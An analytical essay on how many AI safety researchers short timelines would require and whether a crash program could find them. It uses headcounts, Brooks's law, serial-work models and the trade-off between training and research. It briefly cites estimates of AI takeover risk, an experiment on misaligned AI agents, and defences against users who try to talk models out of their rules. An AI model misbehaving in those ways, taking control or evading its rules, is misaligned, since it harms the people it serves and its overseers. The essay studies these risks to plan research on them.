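# How many AI safety researchers short timelines and crash programs would require, and whether they could be found in time

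## Counting the people who do safety research now

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Their field is small compared with the industry that builds those systems, and some of them expect very powerful AI within a few years. A workforce projection based on that expectation estimates how many people would have to work on safety before the deadline and whether employers could find them in time. Any such projection needs a current headcount and a date for the deadline, and both are less certain than the round numbers people quote suggest.

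A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level, usually transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and science about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A short timeline puts the arrival before 2030. Headcounts usually cover technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. One branch of it, interpretability, tries to work out from a model's internals how it produces its answers. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able. The two fields overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. People who work on AI policy, governance and advocacy form a separate, non-technical group.

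Counts of both groups are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. The plans are often for crash programs, projects that get money and people very quickly to meet a deadline, even if this causes waste. The usual models are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon landings.

### The count of September 2025

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated the size of the field one organization at a time. He found organizations through Google and an AI search tool, then checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and the names on its research before settling on what he described as an intuitive guess. His first version, in September 2025, had 620 active technical FTEs at 68 organizations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. A reader then noticed that Apart Research was listed twice. The corrected version has 604 technical FTEs and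 500 non-technical FTEs, with four more organizations on the non-technical list.

Most organizations on the technical list have ten people or fewer. The fifteen larger ones account for nearly 60% of the total. The largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, the AI company Anthropic with 40, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, with 31. An error in the estimate for one of these large organizations would therefore affect the total more than leaving out several small ones.

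McAleese also fitted a curve to his yearly totals since 2010 and estimated that technical FTEs grew 21% a year. In a similar exercise in 2022, he counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical people. His model from that year predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% fewer than he later counted. Some of that gap comes from real growth and some from a longer list, but it is hard to say how much comes from each.

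The true growth rate is more likely above 21% than below it, because McAleese's curve overcounts the early years and so makes growth look slower. He assumed that every organization had its present staff from the day it was founded, so his total for 2010 includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 said it had at most 30 people then, compared with roughly 50 on the curve, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Taken at face value, his headcounts of 300 in 2022 and 604 in 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year.

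Readers objected more broadly in the comments that McAleese had counted only people at organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, while many people do safety research elsewhere. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said this was clearly true in academia, and that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends part of the week on benchmarks and part on alignment methods, and whom his method would not count at all. The technical list also has a gap in China, where it includes only one group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 people.

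Other errors make the count too high. McAleese had counted 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of transformative AI, and McAleese said he could lower the figure. The technical list also includes 38 FTEs at MATS, which runs a research fellowship, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace. Presumably some of those people do more organizing than research.

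The count is probably too low. One commenter noted that McAleese's figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the old post to over 100 in the new one, and suggested that he tends to discover people only after they have been in the field for years. If the same is true today, the commenter estimated, the real number is 50 to 100% higher than the list. McAleese replied that he had included more organizations this time, which fits this explanation. He also said he had changed the formula for past years, which doesn't fit it, so the size of the undercount is uncertain.

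80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the field at a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, which matches the total of McAleese's two lists. But the guide also reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, a course provider that started in 2021, now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the whole field had 1,100 people, about nine in ten would be BlueDot alumni, which is hard to believe. Either the field is much larger or BlueDot defines an AI safety job much more broadly than McAleese does, and quite possibly both are true.

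### What the companies disclose

The entries for the large AI companies drew the most surprise. McAleese gave Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese explained that he had counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and had judged their size partly from what they published. He added that his estimates could be too low because the companies were growing so fast. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information put Anthropic's staff at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. Forty researchers would be a little over 1% of the 2026 staff.

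A newer tally is much larger. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column, Parmy Olson roughly estimated company staffing and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The summary puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

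McAleese counts 85 people at those companies and does not list xAI. Six months of hiring cannot explain a fourfold difference, so most of it must come from what counts as a safety role. As Mentat notes, the column does not define the term. The 373 could include people who study alignment, attack models to find their weak points, moderate abuse of a chatbot, or write policy. A crash program in technical research would draw on the first two groups and hardly at all on the policy writers.

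The companies could say how many safety researchers they employ, but most have declined to. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them for the number of full-time equivalent technical staff on teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", such as interpretability, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check). It also asked them to count each person once and to separate work on the safety of current products from longer-term research. xAI reported three people on AI safety and one on product safety. The Chinese company Zhipu AI called the information confidential, and OpenAI mentioned multiple teams but gave no number.

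A year later the answers were not much better. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without saying how many people were on them, and no figure appears for Google DeepMind. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, gave a number this time, "10+". It said these people worked on immediate product safety, such as filters and defenses against users who try to talk a model out of its rules. They would therefore be included in a loose count of safety researchers but not in one limited to forward-looking research.

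Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to get around this silence by using published research. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to classify which ones concerned safety, based on their titles. The safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that Finke had missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. More seriously, they noted that the companies publish very little of the work that improves their best models, so most of the research that safety work should be compared with is not visible. Finke had said from the start that the link between publications and effort was doubtful. The method may show trends in publishing, but it cannot provide a headcount.

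### Ten times what?

The accuracy of this count matters because people who call for a larger field often state their target as a multiple of its current size. Any error in the count then produces a proportional error in the target.

| Who is in the count | FTEs | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical list, first version | 620 | 6,200 |
| The same list with Olson's tally for the large companies | about 910 | about 9,100 |
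| The same list if the true number is twice as high | 1,240 | 12,400 |
| Technical and non-technical lists together | 1,109 | about 11,100 |

A planner who says "tenfold" could therefore mean anything from about 6,000 people to about 12,000, and the budget and the demands on those training the newcomers would vary greatly across that range. A fixed target of 6,200 people is a tenfold increase if the field has 620 people now, but only a fivefold one if it has 1,240. If the field has been undercounted, a tenfold increase requires more people than expected, while a fixed target is easier to reach. It therefore matters which kind of target an argument supports. An argument based on the work to be done, with so many problems and so many people for each, leads to a fixed number. An argument based on how few people work in the field now tends to lead to a multiple, and it is weaker if the field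 turns out to be larger.

The running example below starts with about 790 technical researchers at the end of 2026 and sets a target of 6,200 by the end of 2029. The starting figure is based on the first row of the table and assumes that McAleese's 21% growth has continued. It could easily be too low by half, and neither figure is a forecast or a recommendation.

### Where forecasts of transformative AI stand

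A timeline counts as short if it puts transformative AI no later than the end of 2029. Forecasters have not agreed on a date, and nothing that happened in 2026 has forced them to. The year did add evidence about how their earlier predictions of AI progress turned out.

In October, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Developments they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

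Todd's own record is part of the evidence. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype. He expected four sources of progress to continue through 2028, and so far all four have: bigger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation spent on each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. But his numerical forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued turned out to be too cautious.

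The research group Epoch AI found fewer errors when it scored a survey of forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests computer security skills. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60%, and the result, after a correction, was 72.6%. So forecasters can get a benchmark right a year ahead, but they underestimated progress in both of the large misses.

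A person could have predicted every FrontierMath result correctly and still be wrong by a decade about when AI will transform the economy, because that also depends on how fast firms and laboratories change the way they work. The scoring makes it harder to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI before 2030 as hype, though it does not show that they are right. It also gives planners a reason to worry more about an early deadline than a late one.

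## Turning a deadline into a headcount

The earlier the deadline, the more people a plan needs. The basic calculation measures work in researcher-years, one of which is what a typical safety researcher gets done in a year:

people needed = researcher-years of work remaining ÷ (years left × output per person)

Output per person is 1 for someone as productive as today's typical researcher, and less for a beginner. If 6,000 researcher-years of work remain, the deadline is three years away and everyone has an output of 1, the work needs 2,000 people. If the deadline moves to 18 months away, it needs 4,000. If average output also falls to one half because many of those people are beginners, it needs 8,000.

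The formula assumes that everyone starts work on the first day. It also assumes that the last person hired adds as much as the first, so its answer is too low if returns diminish as the field grows. Its least realistic assumption may be that all the work can be done in parallel.

Nobody knows how many researcher-years of work remain. Planners have no finished project to estimate from, because nobody has yet made a system much more capable than people reliably safe. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute wrote that no known technical method is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence. Researchers also disagree about what would count as finished. Some want a theory of how to give an AI system a goal safely, while others would settle for tested methods that work on the next generation of systems. Any headcount is therefore only as reliable as the planner's guess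 about the remaining work. With three years left, a planner who guesses 600 researcher-years will conclude that 200 people are enough, far fewer than the field already has, while one who guesses 60,000 will ask for 20,000 people.

It is unclear which years a headcount should cover. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI systems are good enough to do much of the research. If they are right, work done by people before then matters less, and a headcount for all the years before the deadline is misleading. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the forecast's assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI's capabilities.

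### Where the figures come from

Since the amount of work is unknown, people who propose a headcount usually get it in one of three other ways.

The most informative way to arrive at a headcount is to list the open problems and estimate how many people each one needs. The UK team has done part of this. It sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe, and looks for places where proof or evidence is missing. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explained that this breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on in parallel. The team's main example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue with each other under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. One missing piece is a way to find the inputs that make a model behave badly. Interpretability researchers can look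 for a method while others develop debate on the assumption that one will be found.

The UK AI Security Institute team thinks there are now enough well-defined problems to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. This is a better reason for a tenfold increase than most, but it applies only to theorists, and there are very few of them. The organizations under theory in McAleese's list have about 13 FTEs in total. Theorists also work elsewhere, including at the institute itself, but even if there were 100 in all, a tenfold increase would bring the total to only 1,000.

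A headcount based on a problem list assumes that the list is complete, that the problems are separate and that solving them would be enough. Errors in the estimate multiply. A hundred problems with five people each need 500 people, but if the list has missed half of the problems and each one takes ten people, the total is 2,000. Such errors do show up during the work, as new problems appear faster than teams solve the old ones or the solutions don't fit together. The whole approach may also fail. One reader of the team's agenda did not expect debate to work, though he thought many of the smaller problems would be worth solving anyway.

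The second way is to multiply the size of today's field, usually on the grounds that it is so small. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), cited an estimate of 300 full-time technical researchers and called for an effort that matched the gravity of the challenge. That is a good argument for a larger field, but it supports a threefold increase and a hundredfold increase equally well. People who choose a multiple of ten seem to do so largely because it is a round number. Any multiple assumes a known relation between the present size of the field and the size of the job. It is also hard to see how research results could ever show that the multiple was wrong, because if the field grew tenfold and the problems remained, supporters of the multiple could always say that it should have been twentyfold.

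The third way is to count the jobs that employers cannot fill. This assumes that employers have funding for every post worth having and that their hiring plans reflect the deadline, and neither is likely. An organization advertises the posts it can pay for and supervise this year, so its vacancies mostly measure how fast it can grow. If a new grant suddenly doubled the number of vacancies, that would suggest the old figure had measured available funding rather than how many researchers were needed.

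One vacancy figure, 300 to 800 unfilled posts, comes from the AI Safety Researcher Gap Model, a page on the Longterm Wiki. Language models wrote all of this reference site for its creator, who warns that a percentage or grade without a citation may well be a guess by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The gap model does cite a survey, which has its own entry on the wiki, *AI Safety Support Talent Survey*. According to the entry, an organization called AI Safety Support surveys supply and demand in the safety workforce. But the link leads to the organization's home page. The copy that the wiki saved in March 2026 contains a short description of the project, an invitation to a Slack group and a link to a list of resources. It has no survey and no number of vacancies, so the figure cannot be traced to this source.

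The range could still be about right by luck, but it would be little help in estimating the size of a crash program. Filling 300 to 800 posts at the end of 2026 would bring the field to between 1,090 and 1,590 people, a size it would reach anyway in roughly two to four years at its recent growth rate.

### The running example

The running example, which is only an illustration, sets its target as a multiple because people most often state the goal that way. The target of 6,200 technical researchers is ten times McAleese's first 2025 count of 620 and nearly eight times the roughly 790 at the end of 2026, when the program starts. If the field keeps growing 21% a year, it will have about 1,390 by the end of 2029.

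| End of year | Trend growth | Path to 6,200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 790 | 790 | 0 |
| 2027 | 950 | 1,570 | 620 |
| 2028 | 1,150 | 3,120 | 1,970 |
| 2029 | 1,390 | 6,200 | about 4,800 |

To reach the target, the field has to double every year for three years, and the program must find about 4,800 people beyond those who would have come anyway. At 21% annual growth, a tenfold increase from the 2025 count takes 12 years, until 2037. Even at 26%, the rate McAleese's two headcounts imply, it takes ten years, and the field has only about 1,660 people at the end of 2029.

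More than half of the newcomers in the example arrive in the last year. The formula divides up researcher-years, and someone who starts in the autumn of 2029 contributes only a few months. If the field grows smoothly along the path in the table, it does about 7,900 researcher-years of work from 2027 through 2029, compared with about 3,200 under trend growth. The field ends up four and a half times as large as it would have been, but does only about two and a half times as much work before the deadline. If all 6,200 people could start on the first day of 2027, the total would be 18,600 researcher-years.

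So "6,200 people by the end of 2029" is an incomplete target. A planner who has calculated how many researcher-years are missing should also specify when people must start. Hiring 1,000 people in early 2027 adds as much working time before the deadline as hiring 3,000 in early 2029, and the early group also has time to learn.

### Why late additions can slow a project

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, explained the trouble with adding people late in a project. He observed that a project's cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can split up a task and do it without talking to each other, as when they pick cotton.

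His example is a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the job, planned for one month, takes two. If only that part was underestimated, 9 person-months of work remain with two months left. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two to the original three. But the newcomers need a month of training from one of the experienced workers. Only two people do planned work during that month, which leaves 7 person-months of work for five people to do in the last month. The project finishes about as late as it would have with the original three.

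To make up for the training alone, the manager would have had to add four people, not two. Adding people also means dividing the job again, which wastes some finished work, and the parts take longer to test together. Brooks summed this up in what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification.

Communication also takes more time as a team grows. If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. In the running example, the field grows eightfold, from 790 people to 6,200, and the number of pairs grows more than sixtyfold, from about 312,000 to about 19 million. No research field works like that. If the 6,200 worked in teams of ten, there would be 27,900 pairs inside the teams, but the teams could ignore each other only if their problems were separate.

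Brooks's law is about projects that are already late, and a three-year program that hires early is in a better position. People who join in 2027 have time to contribute more work than their training takes up, but those who join in 2029 may not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each newcomer spends the first year learning and produces nothing. The running example then yields about 4,200 researcher-years instead of 7,900, before subtracting the time that experienced researchers spend teaching, and more than 3,000 of the newcomers would contribute nothing before the deadline.

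### Work that has to happen in order

A planner can at least make up for time lost to training by hiring more people earlier. Serial work is harder to speed up because each step needs the result of the one before. *The Mythical Man-Month* gives the example of pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. According to Brooks, a project's sequential steps determine how many months it needs, and the number of independent tasks determines how many people it can use.

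Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this idea to AI alignment in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was arguing against researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that their work helps alignment even more. In his simplified model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

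For a deadline three years away, the formula turns 1,000 person-years into 333 people, less than half the number already in the field. But in Soares's model no number of people would be enough, because even the short pieces of work take five years. If the deadline is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years at once.

In the model, the headcount also depends heavily on output per person. Soares thought it more realistic that the 900 person-years of work would take 1,800 people ten years, because only a tenth of them would do the job correctly, and only half of the time. Average output would then be one twentieth of that of a fully productive researcher. If the five-year minimum did not apply, finishing in three years would take 300 fully productive researchers, or 6,000 people at one twentieth of that output. The 6,000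 is close to the target in the running example only by coincidence, and Soares offered none of these numbers as estimates.

Soares expects long serial steps because of the history of science. He thinks people will need new concepts before they can reliably aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and that such concepts tend to come slowly. Einstein, for example, needed years to develop general relativity. Soares argues that fields in mathematics and physics often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation learns them well enough to see how to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, it can't be solved in five years.

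Soares's argument is a direct objection to a late crash program. He imagines a capabilities researcher who says that there will be plenty of labor once powerful AI is close, because the best scientists will want to work on alignment and there will be money to pay them. Soares answers that this would provide many researcher-years but few calendar years, which are what alignment lacks.

One can accept the argument without accepting the 25-year figure. If three years are left to do the 6,000 researcher-years of work from the start of this section, and a few people must also spend two years on a core of serial work, the effect on the headcount depends on how much of the other work has to wait for their result.

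| Other work that must wait for the core | People needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 for three years |
| Half | 1,500 for two years, then 3,000 for one |
| All | 6,000 in the third year |

So the same amount of work can need a peak of 2,000 people or 6,000. If newcomers were fully productive at once, the workforce in the running example could manage the first two cases but not the third, because it would do only about 4,500 researcher-years of work in 2029. If the core took three years instead of two, and all the other work had to wait for it, no headcount would meet the deadline. A plan that may depend on such a core should therefore start it immediately, before most of the hiring.

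Soares has also argued that the strongest alignment researchers seldom speed each other up, because each new one tends to start a separate line of research. If every line takes 30 years, a hundred of them still take 30 years. A reader replied that the lines will differ in length and only the first success matters. If each line takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of success every year, ten independent lines produce the first success after three years on average. This is probably too generous, because it allows a line to succeed on its first day. If each line needs at least two years and then another 28 on average, the first success takes an average of 4.8 years with ten lines and 2.3 with a hundred, and no number of lines can bring it below two.

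Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from short timelines. He wrote that the field should pursue more approaches at once because the existing teams may not have enough time, and that these approaches should preferably fail for different reasons. He distinguished research leads, who can each open a new line of work, from contributors, who speed up an existing one. He thought leads were scarcer, so the field could meet a headcount target that counts both groups equally and still have too few leads.

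### How well the work divides

The main reply to Soares is that his examples come from theory, while most of today's safety research is not theory. One reader of *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide among many people than mathematics, citing the speed of technical progress in wartime. Soares agrees that many people can study how present systems behave at the same time. A hundred teams can each test a different model, or test the same model for different kinds of failure, with little coordination. Aschenbrenner also regards alignment as a machine-learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models improve.

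Another commenter answered that wartime engineers knew what they were trying to build, whereas alignment researchers do not yet know how to solve their problem even in principle. Once someone works that out, the commenter wrote, an enormous number of engineers could help. This is the case in the third row of the table above, where nearly all of the hiring has to wait.

The underlying disagreement is about how good a solution has to be. Some readers thought practical methods without a full theory might be enough to control AI systems of about human ability, which could then help align their successors. On this view, the serial core is short or can wait until after the deadline, and a large empirical workforce is useful now. If a complete theory is necessary, that workforce mostly produces observations for theorists to use later.

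The UK AI Security Institute team offers some evidence that even theoretical work can be divided among researchers. It describes most of its open questions as modular, meaning that people can work on one without waiting for progress on the others or understanding the whole safety case. But the team also wrote that theory, experiments and engineering inform each other, and that the most useful research depends on what others are doing. Many of the pieces can therefore be worked on at the same time, but someone still has to check that they fit together.

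Choosing and defining the pieces may be the serial part. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main limit on alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and judging which ones matter. AI is quickly taking over the work of running the experiments. If that is right, a program that hires thousands of people to run experiments adds labor where it is already getting cheaper. A planner should separately estimate how many people are needed to decide what the others will do.

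## Deciding whether the extra people should do research

People who agree on a deadline and a budget can still disagree about whom to hire. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) lists three things safe development depends on: methods for building more capable systems safely, good judgment about how dangerous the next step is, and the ability to hold development back when the danger is too great. Researchers supply the methods and much of the judgment, but holding development back depends mostly on governments and company managers. A planner who thinks restraint is the weak point would therefore hire advocates and lawyers before researchers.

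### The case for many more researchers

Aschenbrenner's 2023 case for adding people to the field rested mainly on its neglect. The field has grown since then, but others have given further reasons to expand it. Pfau's 2025 talk offered well-defined problems for newcomers to work on. Leaders of safety organizations who met at a summit in February 2026 broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than funding. Also in 2026, Asya Bergal of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving argued that many people about to join research organizations would do more good by founding or joining groups that bring in and train others.

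Some of the money is already available. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, noted that the UK AI Security Institute, the Future of Life Institute and other funders had recently requested proposals for technical research. It is unclear whether they have enough grantmakers to spend much more.

The program is also cheap compared with what is at stake. The running example adds about 4,700 researcher-years to what the field would do anyway by the end of 2029. At $300,000 per researcher-year, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would cost about $1.4 billion over three years. Computing could raise the total well above that. Governments already spend tens of billions of dollars on subsidies for chip factories.

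At that price a funder can afford to back many approaches that will probably fail. Suppose each line of research has a 2% chance of producing a method that works. Ten independent lines have an 18% chance of producing at least one, and fifty have a 64% chance. Real lines of research often share assumptions and fail together, so the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is lower than 64%.

Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that an extra researcher is more valuable if the deadline is near. The field is growing, so if the deadline comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If each additional person also contributes less than the one before, a researcher added now matters most when time is short. Planners should therefore hedge by putting more into direct research today than their best guess of the date would suggest.

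The same assumption of diminishing returns weakens the case for the last few thousand people. Dickens suggests, for a different part of the field, that the value of extra money may be inversely proportional to what others have already invested. If that holds for researchers, every doubling of the field is worth the same. Going from 790 people to 1,570 would do as much good as going from 3,120 to 6,200, with about a quarter of the hiring, and would happen two years earlier. So neglect is a good argument for roughly doubling the field soon, but a much weaker one for growing it tenfold.

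### When training pays back

Most new researchers need to learn the work from someone who could otherwise be doing it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that training, recruiting and choosing a direction are worth more when done early, because their benefits build up over time. Research on a specific danger is usually worth more later, when people can see the danger clearly and are less likely to work on the wrong problem, unless the research has to happen in a long series of steps. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

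Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. With only three years left, his reasoning favors direct research over training. This is the best objection to a crash program that relies on beginners.

Suppose a researcher has T years left before the deadline. Doing research the whole time yields T researcher-years. If the researcher instead spends the first year only training two people, who then each produce 60% as much as the researcher, the three together produce 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2 researcher-years a year for the remaining T − 1 years. Training therefore yields more research in total only if the deadline is more than about 1.8 years away.

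Training gives more researcher-years than doing research throughout if 2.2 × (T − 1) is greater than T, where T is the number of years left. This is true when T exceeds about 1.8. With three years left, training gives 4.4 researcher-years and research throughout gives 3. With two years left, training gives 2.2 and research throughout gives 2, so almost any setback would reverse the result.

The result depends a good deal on how long the training takes and how good the newcomers become.

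| Assumptions | Time left at which training breaks even | Researcher-years with three years left |
|---|---|---|
| Research throughout, no training | – | 3.0 |
| Two trainees at 60%, one full year of training | 1.8 years | 4.4 |
| The same, but training takes only half the researcher's time | 1.4 years | 4.9 |
| One of the two leaves, or would have joined the field anyway | 2.7 years | 3.2 |
| Both trainees reach only 30% | 2.7 years | 3.2 |
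| Training takes 18 months | 2.8 years | 3.3 |
| Training takes 18 months and both reach only 30% | 4.0 years | 2.4 |
| Training takes two years | 3.7 years | 2.2 |

With three years left, training is still worthwhile under any one of the moderate setbacks in the table. It isn't worthwhile if it takes two years, or if it takes 18 months and the trainees are also weaker than expected. If the researcher spends the second year training two more people while the first two do research, the total rises only from 4.4 to 4.6.

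The example also treats all research done before the deadline as equally useful. If companies need six months to put a result into practice, research from the last six months is wasted under either plan, and the break-even point rises from 1.8 years to 2.3.

In the running example, where the deadline is the end of 2029, training newcomers under the original assumptions stops being worthwhile around the beginning of March 2028. Just over four fifths of the newcomers arrive after that. A program that doubles every year would therefore do most of its training when its experienced people should be doing research. It would do better to hire beginners in 2027 and, from the spring of 2028, take only people who need much less than a year of teaching.

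All this treats the deadline as known. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting powerful AI soon, has a range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks most slow investments, such as training students, finishing a PhD or starting a field, will be worth less than quicker options over the next three years, but can be extremely valuable if there turns out to be more time.

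Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be one, three or eight years away. Research throughout then yields four researcher-years on average. Training yields nothing in the one-year case, 4.4 in the three-year case and 15.4 in the eight-year case, for an average of 6.6. Cotton-Barratt's argument favours research, because work counts for more if the deadline comes early. But in this example, a researcher-year in the one-year case would have to be worth almost nine times as much as one in the other cases for research throughout to match training. Someone who is unsure of the date therefore has a better reason to train people than someone who is certain of three years.

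Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety have hedged enough against short timelines, and may even be betting on them, though he admits that he cannot see everything they are doing.

### Whether political will is scarcer

A different objection is that companies and governments do not use the safety research they already have, so new methods would add little. The head of a think tank that meets European policymakers argued in the summer of 2026 that political will had become the bottleneck. SaferAI, which rates how well companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, but a company that adopted every good practice found at any of its competitors would score 59%.

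The writer also drew on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on much as it does now, and at 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later raised the 7% estimate to 19%. His estimates suggest that political action could greatly reduce the risk, but part of the reduction comes from the extra time an agreement would give technical researchers.

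Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an AI policy group in Washington, estimated that US AI governance has about 203 full-time equivalents in research and 56 in advocacy. Dickens thinks additional money would do more good in advocacy than in research, because advocacy gets much less funding and research tends to need more time than a short timeline allows. He spent three months on his review and says he has no background in policy.

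Even a short delay to the deadline can add as much work as another researcher would. Someone who spends the last three years before the deadline on research contributes at most three researcher-years. A delay gives everyone in the field more time, so it would add the same amount of work in 1.4 days if the field had 790 people, or in about four hours if it had 6,200. A delay is more valuable when there are more researchers, which is a reason to want both.

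But an advocate may achieve no delay, or bring the deadline closer. Dickens believes that talk of how important AI will be has encouraged people to build it, and that advocates should talk about the danger instead. He is less worried about a public backlash. His review of research on protests found that peaceful ones increased support for their cause, and he supposes that milder kinds of advocacy are safe too. He also says that people he respects expect advocacy to backfire, for reasons he doesn't understand.

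Dickens answers the complaint that strict rules are politically impossible by noting that California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, before the governor vetoed it. The vote is evidence that legislatures can pass such bills, but weaker evidence that governments would accept a rule that slowed the leading companies down.

Advocates also depend on research. The head of the think tank uses an experiment on misaligned AI agents in every presentation to policymakers, and asked for more such demonstrations and for research that turns broad concerns into precise legal requirements. A company that followed every existing good practice would still fall 41 points short of a full score, and some of those points presumably require methods that nobody has developed yet.

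Filling the shortage of advocates would take only a small share of the people a crash program needs. The think tank's head would like US AI governance to have at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. With the number of researchers held constant, that means adding between 147 and 552 advocates, while the running example calls for about 4,800 additional people. The writer wants to reach between 100 and 1,000 decision-makers. If each of 1,000 people needed ten meetings a year and an advocate could hold 100 good ones, 100 advocates would be enough. A planner who accepts that political will is scarcer can fill the advocacy posts first and still have to decide what thousands of other people should do.

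### The view that only a halt would be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, thinks no realistic number of researchers would finish in time. MIRI's *The Problem* says that preparing safely for superintelligence, AI substantially better than people at everything, could take several generations of researchers. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. They want an international halt to development until scientists agree that it can continue without destroying humanity.

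MIRI argues against a crash program partly on organizational grounds. A well-funded program would attract many people with strong reasons to exaggerate how promising their own proposals are. Whoever ran it would have to recognize the few experts able to spot a fatal flaw, put them in charge and let them reject every proposal if necessary. MIRI thinks there are too few such experts. Researchers also can't rely on finding fatal flaws by testing methods on a superintelligent system, because the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

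This weakens the argument for many parallel bets. Suppose again that 2% of lines of research produce a method that works, and that one in ten of the others produces a method that only seems to work. Then about one in six of the methods that look successful would work, whether the program funds ten lines or a thousand. Funding more lines makes it more likely that at least one produces a working method, but it doesn't make that method easier to identify. If better tests cut the rate of false successes from one in ten to one in a hundred, about two thirds of the methods that look successful would work.

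If MIRI is right about how hard it is to judge proposals, a crash program should put many of its best people into testing other people's methods. MIRI would answer that no test on weaker systems settles how a much stronger one will behave. Researchers disagree about this more than about how many people are needed, and hiring more people does not resolve the disagreement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has gone further. A discussion of the *miri 2024 mission and strategy update* quotes him as doubting that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough, because today's institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that policymakers who cannot tell the difference also cannot tell whether Yudkowsky is right, and suggested giving them other reasons to slow down as well. This matters for planners because a halt depends on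 the judgment of the same governments that MIRI does not trust to run a research program.

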